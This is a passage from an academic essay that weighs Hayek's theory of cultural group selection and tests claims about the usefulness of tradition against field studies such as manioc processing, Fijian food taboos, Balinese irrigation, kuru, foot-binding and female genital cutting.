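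If this is right, a rule can reflect effects that nobody ever noticed. Mill's test for trusting a custom required people to have seen that it worked. In Hayek's account nobody needs to have seen this, because the groups with worse rules have shrunk or disappeared.

The account also supports the guidance claim. Someone thinking of breaking a contract can see how it would affect the other party but not people further off. Suppose breaking it would do 10 units of good if he is right and 5 units of visible harm if he is wrong. By the test set out earlier, he needs to be right only a third of the time. If the true harm, including what he cannot see, is 40, he needs to be right 80% of the time. This supports the advice in *Freedom, Reason, and Tradition* that people should treat the rules as valuable in themselves, because they can rarely know what depends on following them in a particular case.

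But people cannot see all the harm that keeping a rule causes either. Merchants who honour a price-fixing agreement may never meet the customers who can't afford the higher prices. Not knowing a rule's remote effects is therefore a reason to follow it only if we have grounds for thinking those effects are mostly good. Hayek's reason for thinking so was that competition between groups had selected the rule, so his case for tradition depends on how well that selection works.

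### Changing one rule at a time

Hayek thought that reason could criticise and reject single inherited rules, but that nobody could design a whole new moral code, because nobody knows what all the existing rules do. People also learn the standards by which they judge the rules from the same tradition. He therefore put the burden of proof on reformers, whereas Mill had put it on anyone who defended a restriction or an inequality. Before 1870, Hayek's principle would have given a presumption in favour of the existing rules on married women's property, and Mill's a presumption against them.

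In 1960 Hayek saw an advantage in rules enforced only by social pressure. Someone who feels strongly enough can break such a rule and accept the disapproval, and groups with slightly different rules can live side by side, so people can compare the results. A law, by contrast, changes for everyone at once. Coverture did not allow this kind of experiment because ordinary couples could not opt out of it.

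In 1988 Hayek recommended "immanent criticism", which means checking whether the parts of a moral code are consistent with one another and adjusting those that are not. His examples were studies of copyright and patents, and of the Roman idea that an owner may use or abuse his property however he likes. A Victorian reformer could have used this method against coverture by arguing that it is inconsistent for a society based on property and contract to deny both to wives.

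But the result depends on the rest of the code. In a society that also kept girls out of school and gave all inheritances to sons, a rule that let wives own property would be inconsistent with the others, and applying the method would mean abolishing it. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a comment on the book, criticizes the book for giving little clear advice about how to act.

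### Growth and well-being

Hayek saw no reason to think that the selection of practices that fed more people had much to do with happiness. He suspected that people who aimed simply at happiness would have lost out to people who just wanted to stay alive. He also denied that whatever survives is good, pointing out that cockroaches have survived too. According to Caldwell, Hayek had already written in 1960 that social evolution brings more knowledge but may not bring more satisfaction.

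Hayek claimed that the world could not feed its present population without property, contract and trade, and that abandoning them would condemn a large part of mankind to poverty and death. If he is right, these rules are extremely useful. But his claim is little help in deciding whether one version of them is better than another, for example whether a market economy should tax inheritances.

A group's success can differ greatly from its members' well-being. Suppose that societies A and B each begin with 1,000 people. A grows by 3% a year and has an average well-being of 4, while B grows by 1% a year and has an average of 6.

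| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being at the start | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Growth in a century | 19-fold | 2.7-fold |
| People after a century | 19,200 | 2,700 |
| Total well-being after a century | 76,900 | 16,200 |

Society A overtakes B in total well-being after about 21 years, and after a century its total is nearly five times B's. Sidgwick, who wanted to maximise the total, would have preferred A's rules, while someone who cared only about the average would have preferred B's. The average across both societies falls from 5 to about 4.2 because most people now live in A, although neither society has become less happy.

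A's advantage also depends on what happens when it runs out of land. At the same growth rate, it would have about 370,000 people after a second century. Crowding might well make them worse off, and this would not show up in growth figures until people began to die or leave. At year 100, A's total welfare would still be larger than B's as long as its average welfare stayed above 0.84, so someone who judged societies by total welfare could approve of one in which life was barely worth living.

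It also matters where A's new people come from. Hayek mentioned both births and newcomers, but they are different kinds of evidence. If 10,000 people move to A from a place where the average is 2, and then live as well as everyone else in A, they gain 2 each on average, and we can count that as an improvement without deciding whether creating new lives is good. People who move by choice also usually expect to be better off. Boyd and Richerson used a model in *Voting with Your Feet* (2009) to show that if people tend to move from worse-off to better-off groups and adopt the local rules, good rules can spread without any group dying out.

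This is probably the best link between a group's growth and its members' well-being, but it holds only for people who are free to leave. Plantation populations grew when slave ships arrived, but that growth was not evidence that anyone wanted to live under the planters' rules. An English wife who left her husband in 1850 had no legal right to her own earnings and usually could not take the children, so if few wives left, that is weak evidence that marriage suited them.

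### Does a rule have to help anyone?

Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, argued that Hayek first said people keep a rule because it benefits each person who keeps it, then switched, without saying so, to the claim that they keep it because it benefits their group. Vanberg also pointed out that every market depends on particular rules, which either private people or the state enforce. So even if markets do good, we still have to ask which rules they need and why anyone would keep them.

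Suppose that 31 families live beside a stream that floods, and a rule requires each family to clear a stretch of ditch. Clearing it leaves the family 2 units worse off and each of the other 30 families 0.1 units better off. If everyone does it, each family gains 3 units from the others' work and loses 2 from its own, a net gain of 1. A family that stops clearing still gains 3 and loses nothing. If people copy the most successful families, fewer and fewer will follow the rule, even though the village needs it. The village might in time have outgrown its neighbours, but only if its families had kept clearing the ditches.

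Geoffrey Hodgson replied in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Evolution* (1991). He agreed that the theory conflicted with Hayek's own principle that social facts should be explained by the actions of individuals, but thought Hayek should have given up the principle. He asked why, if we must always explain groups by individuals, we should not go on to explain individuals by their genes.

A better answer to the case of the ditch came from research on how people learn. Stone (2010), in *The Current Evidence for Hayek's Cultural Group Selection Theory*, explains why many biologists had given up on group selection. A bird that warns its flock of a hawk helps the flock but attracts the hawk's attention, so within the flock the silent birds leave more young. Selection between flocks can outweigh this only if some flocks die out and few birds move between them. Among people, however, newcomers can adopt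 the local customs, and a group can disappear without anyone dying if its members scatter and join other groups. Conformity and punishment also keep members of a group similar to one another and different from their neighbours. Cultural group selection, the spread of a practice because groups that have it outcompete, absorb or are copied by others, can therefore happen much more easily than genetic group selection.

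This answers Vanberg's worry about the families who stop clearing their ditches, since their neighbours could punish them. But punishment can also keep a harmful rule in place, as the previous section's models showed, so the argument depends entirely on competition between groups to favour useful rules over harmful ones.

Robert Sugden doubted that competition between groups was the right way to explain which rules survive. In *The Evolution of the Market* he suggested asking how rules survive and multiply, rather than how groups do. Many deadly viruses have spread very successfully through human populations. A rule can likewise spread from one group to another because each person who adopts it gains something, whether or not the group as a whole does.

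Sugden's example is a people who live by farming and fishing for themselves. A few of them begin to trade with a commercial society and do better than their neighbours. Suppose everyone had 5 units before, and the first traders get 8. Their neighbours copy them, and the fishermen now fish for the whole region as well as for their own families. If the fish die out, everyone may end up with 4. Every family made a sensible choice, and trade spread without any help from population growth. He thought markets probably do increase the population, but that we cannot infer this from the fact that they spread.

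His version does give some evidence of benefit, since a rule that people freely adopt for their own advantage must benefit them, at least at first. This evidence doesn't show that they remain better off once everyone has adopted the rule, or that outsiders were unharmed.

Even if group competition worked as Hayek supposed, it would select whole sets of rules at once. If reliable contracts added 1.5 percentage points to a society's annual population growth and barring wives from owning property subtracted 0.3, a society with both rules would grow 1.2 points faster than an otherwise similar society with neither. After two centuries it would have about ten times as many people as the other, and its neighbours might copy both rules. The population of England and Wales doubled between 1801 and 1851, when the courts enforced both contracts and coverture. A historian could not tell from that growth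 alone which rule had helped.

### How quickly groups replace one another

Hayek's own history suggests that competition between groups can work slowly. In his account, ancient Egypt had strong private property until the state began to take control, and then lived under state socialism for two thousand years. He blamed strong governments for similar reversals in Rome and China. His account explains why competition did not always favour the rules he admired, but it also implies that a society can keep rules he thought inferior for many centuries.

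Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tried to measure the speed of cultural group selection in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995). They used anthropologists' records of New Guinea, where small groups had fought one another until colonial governments stopped the fighting. For several peoples, they counted how many local groups had broken up over periods of up to fifty years. Between about 2% and 31% of groups broke up in each 25-year generation, depending on the people. When a group broke up, most of its members usually survived and went to live with relatives or allies elsewhere.

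From these rates, they estimated that a single beneficial practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a region by this process. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that a tenth of the groups have a useful rule, that groups with it never break up, and that an offshoot of a surviving group replaces each group that breaks up. If a fifth of the groups without the rule break up in each generation, the rule takes about 500 years to reach nine-tenths of the groups. If only a tenth break up, it takes about 1,040 years. Few rules can protect groups so completely. If 15% of groups with the rule and 20% of groups without it break up in each generation, the rule needs about 1,800 years.

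This pace is fast enough to have shaped the moral rules of early farming societies, but much too slow to explain most changes of the past two centuries. Parliament gave wives in Britain control of their earnings and then of their property within twelve years. Imitation can work at that speed, so Hayek's earlier version of the theory fits recent history better than his later one. But people who imitate a successful country have to guess which of its rules made it successful, and the example of contracts and coverture shows how easily they could guess wrong.

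Soltis and his colleagues measured how often groups disappeared, but not whether groups with more beneficial rules lasted longer. A group might have broken up because it was small, had few allies or lived on bad land. The claim that competition between groups improves their rules depends on whether beneficial rules help groups survive at least as much as on how fast the competition works.

In *Cultural Group Selection Plays an Essential Role in Explaining Human Cooperation* (2016), Richerson and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and argued that human groups meet the requirements for selection because they differ in their customs, pass these customs on, and gain or lose by them. Some of the evidence came from Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), who compared answers to the World Values Survey in neighbouring countries. They estimated that cultural differences between neighbours were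 more than ten times as large as genetic ones, relative to the variation within each country. Competition between groups could act on cultural differences this large, but the estimate does not show that it has.

Critics replied that people may cooperate for other reasons, such as to protect their reputations or to get help in return. They also questioned whether the differences between groups are cultural. Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and Ecology Drive Variation in Cooperation across Human Populations*, studied 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India. Villagers played a game in which they could contribute money to a common fund, and could also take or leave a share of salt, which they valued. Although the villages had the same culture, they differed in cooperation about as much as whole societies had in earlier studies. If local conditions such as village size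 can produce differences this large, a researcher who samples one village from each society may mistake them for differences in inherited rules.

Handley and Mathew tested a more specific prediction in *Human Large-Scale Cooperation as a Product of Competition between Cultural Groups* (2020). They asked 759 Kenyan herders from nine clans in four ethnic groups about their moral beliefs and their willingness to cooperate with members of other clans and ethnic groups. People were more willing to cooperate with groups whose culture resembled their own. We would expect this if competition had favoured rules for cooperating within a culture, but groups that already cooperate may also grow more alike by trading and intermarrying. The finding also does not show that the clans with the best rules are best off, or that they treat everyone else well.

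### Outsiders and war

A society may also grow by taking what other people need. Suppose society A would have grown by 1% a year on its own land, but grew by 3% because it drove 10,000 people off theirs, all of whom died. Without the conquest, A's total well-being after a century would have been about 10,800, and the conquest added about 66,000 to that. But if the people it drove out had an average well-being of 5 and would also have grown by 1% a year, their total after a century would have been about 135,000. Someone who counted only A's members would judge its rules very successful, even though the conquest destroyed about twice as much well-being as it added.

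Competition between groups may even favour rules that harm outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated populations in which people could be generous or selfish to their own group, and tolerant or hostile to others. Generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders seldom became common on their own, but they could spread together because groups with both traits tended to win wars. For example, soldiers' willingness to risk their lives for one another helps their own group but makes them more dangerous to others.

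Hayek wanted to restrain these instincts. He argued that people have to give up their natural aggression towards outsiders if the same rules are to cover strangers across state borders. Trade gives them a reason to, because they gain more by trading with outsiders than by killing them. Sugden was not convinced that trading societies would win a war. An army depends on command, and a country with a badly run planned economy may still command its army well. Hayek's own book gives the example of Rome, which subdued Corinth and Carthage, the most advanced trading cities of their region, after they had neglected their armies for commerce.

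War also strongly influenced which societies grew. Turchin and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity*, used a database of past societies to compare 17 possible causes of growth in their size and complexity. The best fit to the record combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Hayek's theory can explain the more productive farming, since property may encourage people to farm better. But if a society spread because it had cavalry, we can't infer from its spread whether its rules on promises or marriage were good.

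Peaceful growth can also help or harm outsiders. Sugden imagined a society that hires migrant workers from a faster-growing neighbour. As the neighbour's population rises, its workers ask for lower wages, and the society that hires them can support more people too. He also imagined farmers who live next to hunters. As the farmers multiply, they fence off more land, the game disappears, and the hunters die out or take up farming. Both sides agree to the hiring, but the farmers fence the land without the hunters' consent. Rules of property and contract would have protected the hunters only if the farmers had accepted that the hunters already owned the land.

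## Field studies of useful and harmful customs

A society's growth depends on all its rules, and on its soil, neighbours and weapons, so the effect of any one rule is hard to isolate. Field researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by studying a single custom and counting the people it helps and hurts. In two of their best-known cases, both about food, people seem to have followed a good custom for generations without knowing why it was good.

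### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds more than 500 million people. Its bitter varieties grow well in poor soil, partly because they contain compounds that deter insects by releasing cyanide. Someone who eats a bitter root raw may soon vomit. Smaller doses of cyanide over many years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich discussed manioc in a chapter of *The Secret of Our Success* that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. Henrich wrote that societies in the Americas that have relied on bitter manioc for thousands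 of years show no sign of chronic cyanide poisoning.

He imagined a Tukanoan mother who decides that the process is meant to remove the bitter taste. She tries a shorter method, finds that the bitterness goes, and has more time for her children. Nothing seems wrong until years later, when her family begins to fall ill. Her neighbours could hardly have warned her, because the full process works so well that few of them have ever seen a case of poisoning. Such a practice is causally opaque, meaning that it works although its users do not know why.

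Boiling is a poor substitute for fermentation. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling, baking or frying fresh cassava roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide in them, probably because heat disables the enzymes that would break down the compounds that contain it. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* gives 100 to 500 milligrams per kilogram as a common range for fresh bitter roots, and says that traditional fermentation removes more than 90%. A root with 300 milligrams per kilogram would therefore keep at least 150 after boiling but less than 30 after fermentation, and pressing out the water removes more. The international limit for cassava flour is 10 milligrams per kilogram.

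Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubted that the custom requires as much faith as Henrich supposed. The laborious steps also remove the bitterness and prevent immediate illness, so women can see what those steps are for. Only the wait has a hidden purpose. Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich had used, told Mercier and Morin that the delay gives the bread a sour taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer, and that it takes time but no effort. They allowed that people may have acquired this taste from the custom itself, and suggested testing this by offering bread made with and without the delay to people from other cultures.

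If Tukanoans wait because they like sour bread, a woman can follow the custom without overriding her own judgement. The manioc case is then still good evidence that a custom can be useful for reasons nobody knows, but it is weaker evidence for the guidance claim.

The physician Hans Rosling, quoted by a reader replying to Mercier and Morin, described what happened when people in Mozambique skipped cassava processing. In 1981, after a terrible harvest, the government was paying very high prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields, and many of them became paralysed. Rosling wrote that everyone had always known that cassava needs three days of processing. They broke the rule because they were hungry, not because they had reasoned that it was pointless.

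The Tukanoan custom may be useful without being the best available. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, noted that Tukanoans grow mainly bitter varieties although they could grow kinds with little cyanide, and hypothesized that the bitter kinds yield more. A fair comparison would weigh the larger harvest, which feeds the whole family, against the work, which is done by the women and takes a quarter of their day.

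### Fijian food taboos

People need not think it immoral to process manioc badly, but a taboo is closer to a moral rule because they expect other people or supernatural powers to punish anyone who breaks it. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein.

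Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins. Microscopic algae produce the toxins, small fish eat the algae and larger fish eat the small ones, so the toxins build up most in big predators. The toxins can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once. The acute symptoms lasted about a week.

The researchers then asked women about 17 foods. More than 87% said that a pregnant woman must not eat rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark or sea turtle, the five most toxic items on the list. Fewer than 5% said this of yams, fruit, vegetables and four other foods. The women seem to have had little idea why the rule existed. Henrich wrote in his book that some expected a mother who ate shark to have a baby with rough skin.

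Finally, 75 women recalled when they had suffered fish poisoning over their adult lives, which included 269 pregnancies.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Cases of fish poisoning per 100 women per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 |
| Pregnant | 4.3 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 |

The figures for the last 28 weeks of pregnancy exclude the early months, when nausea makes many women avoid all fish. On average a woman spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos explain the whole difference in rates, they prevented about one case of poisoning for every four women.

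Henrich and Henrich acknowledged that something other than the taboos might have lowered the rates. Because nearly all the women kept the taboos, there was hardly anyone to compare them with. Breastfeeding women observe fewer taboos (most eat turtle again, and nearly half eat shark), yet they had the lowest rate. Henrich and Henrich suggested that women become more resistant to the toxins after giving birth. But if resistance changes the rates that much, they are a poor measure of the taboos' effect. The researchers also did not measure what mothers lost by giving up turtles and moray eels, which are prized foods, or whether their babies were healthier.

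Most women had learned the taboos from their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter mentioned "wise women", a few respected older women who knew about medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5% mentioned learning anything from their own experience. Henrich and Henrich argued that good practices can accumulate and last if people mostly copy their families but sometimes correct what they learned by copying the most knowledgeable person around.

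The same habits of learning can also produce useless taboos. About a fifth of the women avoided pork, and some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but look like moray eels. The women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the general opinion on other foods less often than those who ate them (87% against 93%), which suggests that they had been taught less clearly and had guessed from the resemblance.

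### Water and grazing

Researchers who study how people share water or land have to ask who gains at whose expense, a question that doesn't arise with fish poisoning. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing found an unusually clear case in Bali, where rice farmers belong to local associations. Groups of these associations meet at water temples to agree when each will flood and plant its fields.

If the farmers all plant together, they all need water at once, and those downstream run short. If neighbours plant at different times, rats and insects move from one ripe field to the next. Lansing and the economist John Miller modelled this in 2005. Suppose a full harvest is worth 10, a water shortage lowers that by 3 for the downstream farmers, and pests lower it by 4 for both groups when they plant at different times. Planting together gives 10 upstream and 7 downstream, while planting separately gives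 6 each, so both groups want to plant together. The upstream farmers don't need to share the water, but they do need their neighbours to leave their fields fallow at the same time, which gives the downstream farmers something to bargain with.

If pests reduced each harvest by only 1, planting at different times would give each group 9. The downstream farmers would prefer this, but the upstream farmers would not, so the agreement would break down. The Balinese arrangement therefore depends on the pests as well as the ritual.

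In the 1970s the government urged farmers to plant new varieties of rice as often as they could, and many abandoned the temple schedules. Pests multiplied and water ran short, and farmers later went back to planting together. Studies of customs rarely include a case where enough people tried the alternative to show its effects. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the farmers changed their rice and fertiliser at the same time as their schedules.

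The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected similar cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. An official fined anyone who sent more, and kept half of the fine. Villagers could see the state of the grass and who was overgrazing it, and they had a say in the rule. But the rule favoured families with more hay, and an earlier statute barred outsiders who bought land in Törbel from using the common pasture. Ostrom also described failures, such as Sri Lankan fishers who kept adding nets to a shared beach until there was little profit for anyone.

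### The Fore feasts

The Fore of highland New Guinea used to mourn their dead by cooking and eating them, as an act of respect and affection. Women and children took part more than men did. By the 1950s a disease the Fore called kuru was killing about 200 of them a year. People with kuru first lost their balance, then the ability to stand or swallow, and usually died within about a year. Most of the adults who died were women, and in some villages men came to outnumber women by more than two to one.

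The Fore of Papua New Guinea blamed sorcerers for kuru, a fatal brain disease. In the 1960s researchers transmitted kuru to chimpanzees by injecting them with brain tissue from people who had died of it. Anthropologists including Shirley Lindenbaum traced the pattern of deaths to funeral feasts at which the Fore ate their dead, a custom they had taken up only a few generations earlier. Colonial officials and missionaries had mostly stopped the feasts by about 1960, and almost nobody born after that has developed the disease. People who had attended the feasts as children were still dying of it more than forty years later.

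Kuru and manioc poisoning both appear years after the meals that cause them, and nobody could have worked out the connection by watching. In Henrich's example, a mother who trusts her ancestors' way of preparing manioc keeps her family healthy, but a Fore mother who trusted her ancestors' custom gave her children infected food. When followers can't see a custom's effects, that is a reason to be careful about changing it, but not a reason to expect the effects to be good.

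### Foot-binding and genital cutting

Unlike the harm from the Fore's feasts, the harm from foot-binding was visible to the Chinese mothers who bent a young daughter's toes under her foot and tied them there. Even so, the custom lasted for about a thousand years before ending in a generation. Big Think's *How to Change Society* cites a group of families south of Beijing in which 99% of the women born before 1890 had bound feet, and none of those born after 1919 did.

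In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) treated both customs as marriage conventions. Infibulation is a severe form of female genital cutting in which the cutter closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. Mackie traced the customs to societies where powerful men kept many women and wanted to be sure which children were theirs. Other families copied them, until a girl who had not undergone the custom could not find a husband. In UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10*, Mackie said of the parents, "They do it because they love their daughters."

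The mathematics is the same as for the exaggerating traders. Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to a family, cutting a daughter takes away 2, and families marry only those who follow the same custom. If everyone cuts, each family gets 8, and if nobody does, each gets 10. A family that stops alone gets 0. If x is the share of families that cut, a family that cuts can expect 10x − 2 and one that doesn't can expect 10(1 − x), so cutting gives a family more whenever x is above 60%. A village could therefore keep the custom even if every family would prefer that everyone stopped.

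A community could also abandon such a custom quickly if more than 40% of families stopped together. Mackie credited the end of foot-binding to associations of parents who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. He later learned that some villages in Senegal, whose reformers had never heard of his theory, had invented the same kind of pledge against genital cutting. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, however, drew on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly Chinese women to argue that families bound girls' feet partly to keep them sitting at handwork such as spinning, and stopped when factories made the work worthless.

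Development agencies spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that followed Mackie's reasoning. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested whether that reasoning fits Sudan. If families have to match one another, almost every community should have a cutting rate near 0% or near 100%, because rates in between are unstable.

Parents may lie to officials about cutting, so the researchers looked for visible signs that a girl had been cut. In Sudan's Gezira state, families put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities, and doctors asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

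Only one community had a rate of 100%. The rest were in between, spread fairly evenly with no gap between low and high. A community might still have contained two groups, one that cut and one that did not, each marrying only within itself. Efferson and colleagues therefore gave 2,260 adults a test of how quickly they associated cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two groups with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one.

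Some families in every community did say they would refuse a marriage over cutting, so Mackie's mechanism operated in some places. But cutting families seemed to live next door to families who did not cut. Vogt told the University of Zurich that many families cut for private reasons unrelated to matching their neighbours, and that a public pledge might attract only those already inclined to stop. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* also casts doubt on the convention account for one community there, and reports mixed success for public declarations.

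A defender of Mackie could say that Gezira was still moving from one stable state to the other. *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* reports that 87% of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49 had undergone cutting and that 52% wanted the practice to stop. But it describes the decline among younger women as steady and modest, whereas Mackie's model predicts a rapid collapse once enough families have stopped.

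The dispute is about why a harmful custom lasts. Nobody in it thinks that cutting does girls any good, and Efferson and colleagues cite an estimate that the 15-year-old girls of six African countries will lose nearly 130,000 years of life to complications in pregnancy and childbirth linked to cutting. If Mackie is right, people may know that a custom is bad but be unable to abandon it. If the Sudanese data are typical, many people keep a harmful custom because they believe in it, so their sincere approval is no evidence that it does good.

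### Edgerton and Singh against charitable explanations

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton complained that his colleagues assumed any long-lasting custom must serve some purpose, and then looked until they found one. He argued that researchers should investigate whether a custom helps people, and he looked for signs that it doesn't, such as illness, population loss and widespread discontent. He did not claim that most customs are harmful.

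One of his examples was the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, who believed that semen made women fertile. On a bride's wedding night, several men of her husband's lineage had intercourse with her. The custom caused infections that left many women infertile, and the Marind-anim kept up their numbers by raiding their neighbours and taking children. Judged by the group's survival, the custom would have counted as a success.

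In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* (2017), Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki suggested a reason why such failures are not random. They argued that people push for rules that suit themselves, and that a society's rules reflect who is best able to enforce what they want. When power is fairly equal, the result may look like a rule for the common good. In Törbel, for example, every villager wanted everybody else's cows off the grass, and in Bali each group of farmers could hurt the other. When one side has most of the power, the same process produces rules that serve that side.

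Food taboos can be useful or harmful. *Food taboos* describes peoples of Papua New Guinea who forbid menstruating women to eat fresh meat, juicy bananas and red forest fruit. They say that otherwise traps would fail and trees would stop bearing fruit. The article finds that many taboos there protect health, but that some sections of society also tend to reserve certain foods for themselves. A custom's age and the sincere reasons people give for it are not enough to show whether it is useful or harmful, but it helps to ask who goes without the food and who eats it.

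### Sorting the cases by Mill's test

Mill thought a custom was evidence of its own value only if people had kept it because experience showed that it achieved good ends.

| Custom | Did people keep it because they saw that it worked? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grating and washing manioc | Yes, it removed bitterness and prevented sickness | Useful |
| Leaving manioc for two days | No, at least not for its effect on health | Useful |
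| Fijian taboos in pregnancy | Mostly not, they copied older women | Probably useful |
| Balinese planting schedules | Yes, especially after abandoning them | Useful |
| Grazing limit in Törbel | Yes | Useful to villagers |
| Fore mortuary feasts | No, they did not know the effect | Very harmful |
| Foot-binding | They saw that bound girls married | Harmful |
| Genital cutting | Some saw that cut girls married | Harmful |

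The customs that clearly pass the test are all useful, but those that fail include both useful and harmful ones, which supports the suspicion that the test is too strict. Abolishing every custom here that failed would have saved many of the Fore, but it would also have poisoned the Tukanoans.

Foot-binding is the hardest case for the test. Chinese mothers knew from centuries of experience that girls with bound feet found husbands, and they considered marriage a good end. Mill could exclude the custom only by relying on the other half of his argument, that people should also have tried the alternative, and one unbound girl among a thousand bound ones would not have been a trial of it.

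A simpler way to sort the customs in the table, which works nearly as well, is to ask how soon people find out that a custom is harming them and whether they can do anything about it. Balinese farmers find out at the next harvest and can change their plans for the one after. The Fore found out decades later, if at all. A girl whose family cuts her finds out at once, but at about six years old she can do little about it.

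### How the cases were chosen

We can't estimate what share of customs are useful from these eight cases, because nobody picked them at random. Henrich chose manioc and Edgerton chose the Marind-anim because they are surprising. One objection, from an online discussion of Henrich's book that is also titled *The Secret of Our Success*, is that if rain dances, which bring no rain, don't count as evidence against the theory, manioc shouldn't count as evidence for it.

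The odds that the Fijian taboos match the most toxic foods by luck depend on how villages choose their taboos. A village that picked 5 foods blindly from a list of 17 would have a 1 in 6,188 chance of hitting the five most toxic. But people don't choose taboos blindly. The Fijian name for the forbidden fish means roughly "fish that must be sliced", which suggests a rule about size, and size is a good guide to ciguatera. If each village picked at random from, say, 50 simple rules of this kind, and one of them fit the danger, about two villages in 100 would pick that rule by luck. *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to the Fijian study, mentions taboos on toxic sea creatures elsewhere in Oceania. That makes luck a less likely explanation, unless the islanders inherited the rule from common ancestors.

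Taboos in other places look much worse. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women gave up milk, eggs, fruit and vegetables, and contrasts them with the Fijian study. According to *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study from rural Ghana, such prohibitions usually do not match medical advice. In the Indonesian fishing households of *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, mothers kept fish from infants, and breastfeeding women avoided several kinds of fish and shellfish. As in Fiji, they had learned these rules from their mothers. But nutritionists tend to study taboos they suspect of doing harm, so this sample is biased too.

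One remedy is to test an explanation on cases that were not chosen to fit it. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman examined 4,578 traditional recipes and found that cooks in hot countries use more of the spices that kill bacteria, which would make sense if the recipes had evolved to prevent food poisoning. In 2021, Lindell Bromham and colleagues repeated the test with more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines. They confirmed that hot countries have spicier food, but found little sign that infection was the reason. Countries with spicy food differ from others in many ways, including how poor they are.

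Food customs are also more likely than most to be useful, because everybody eats every day, the people who eat badly are often the ones who suffer, and a household can change its diet without asking permission. Rules about whom to marry, obey or punish have none of these advantages. Even if most food customs turned out to be useful, expecting the same of most moral rules would be risky.

### Approval in sixty societies

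In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They fixed the societies and the questions in advance to avoid choosing striking cases. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

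The researchers used an archive of anthropologists' writings on 60 societies, which others had already selected to represent the regions of the world. They read 3,460 paragraphs about morality and recorded whether people treated any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of these 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in the Pacific, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

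The result of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and missing evidence does not show approval. Readers could count a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as a favourable judgement, and it is hard to imagine a passage using such words to condemn the behaviour. Two of the three readers co-wrote the study. The third reader's first answers on fairness agreed with theirs little more often than chance, mainly because that reader also counted ordinary sharing. The readers settled these differences by discussion.

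The theory can also accommodate exceptions. Curry and colleagues held that people condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with some larger cooperation, and they explained the Chuuk thieves as a case of one cooperative value outweighing another. Sidgwick defended his claim that common morality is unconsciously utilitarian in much the same way.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the survey in *Moral universals* (2024). They built a dictionary of words connected with each of the seven values and had a computer count those words in writings on 256 societies, 196 of them new to the survey. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions. Word counts quickly show which subjects come up when anthropologists describe a people's morals, but reading the texts is a better guide to what those people thought right.

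Agreement on this scale suggests that the seven kinds of rule meet needs that people have everywhere. Every society has children who need care and disputes over possessions, and it would be strange if so many peoples had approved of returning favours and none had benefited from it. This gives the usefulness claim some support but, like Moore's argument about property, it does not show which version of a rule a society should have.

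We also can't tell from approval of cooperation what people cooperate to do. The study's list of examples includes taking revenge for a relative's death, favouring one's own group, and going to war to defend it. A feud therefore counts as cooperation just as a shared harvest does, and the harm to the other side of the feud isn't counted. The list also includes obedience to "those above you in a hierarchy". If Victorian England had been one of the sixty societies, a paragraph praising obedient wives would have counted as another favourable judgement of cooperation.

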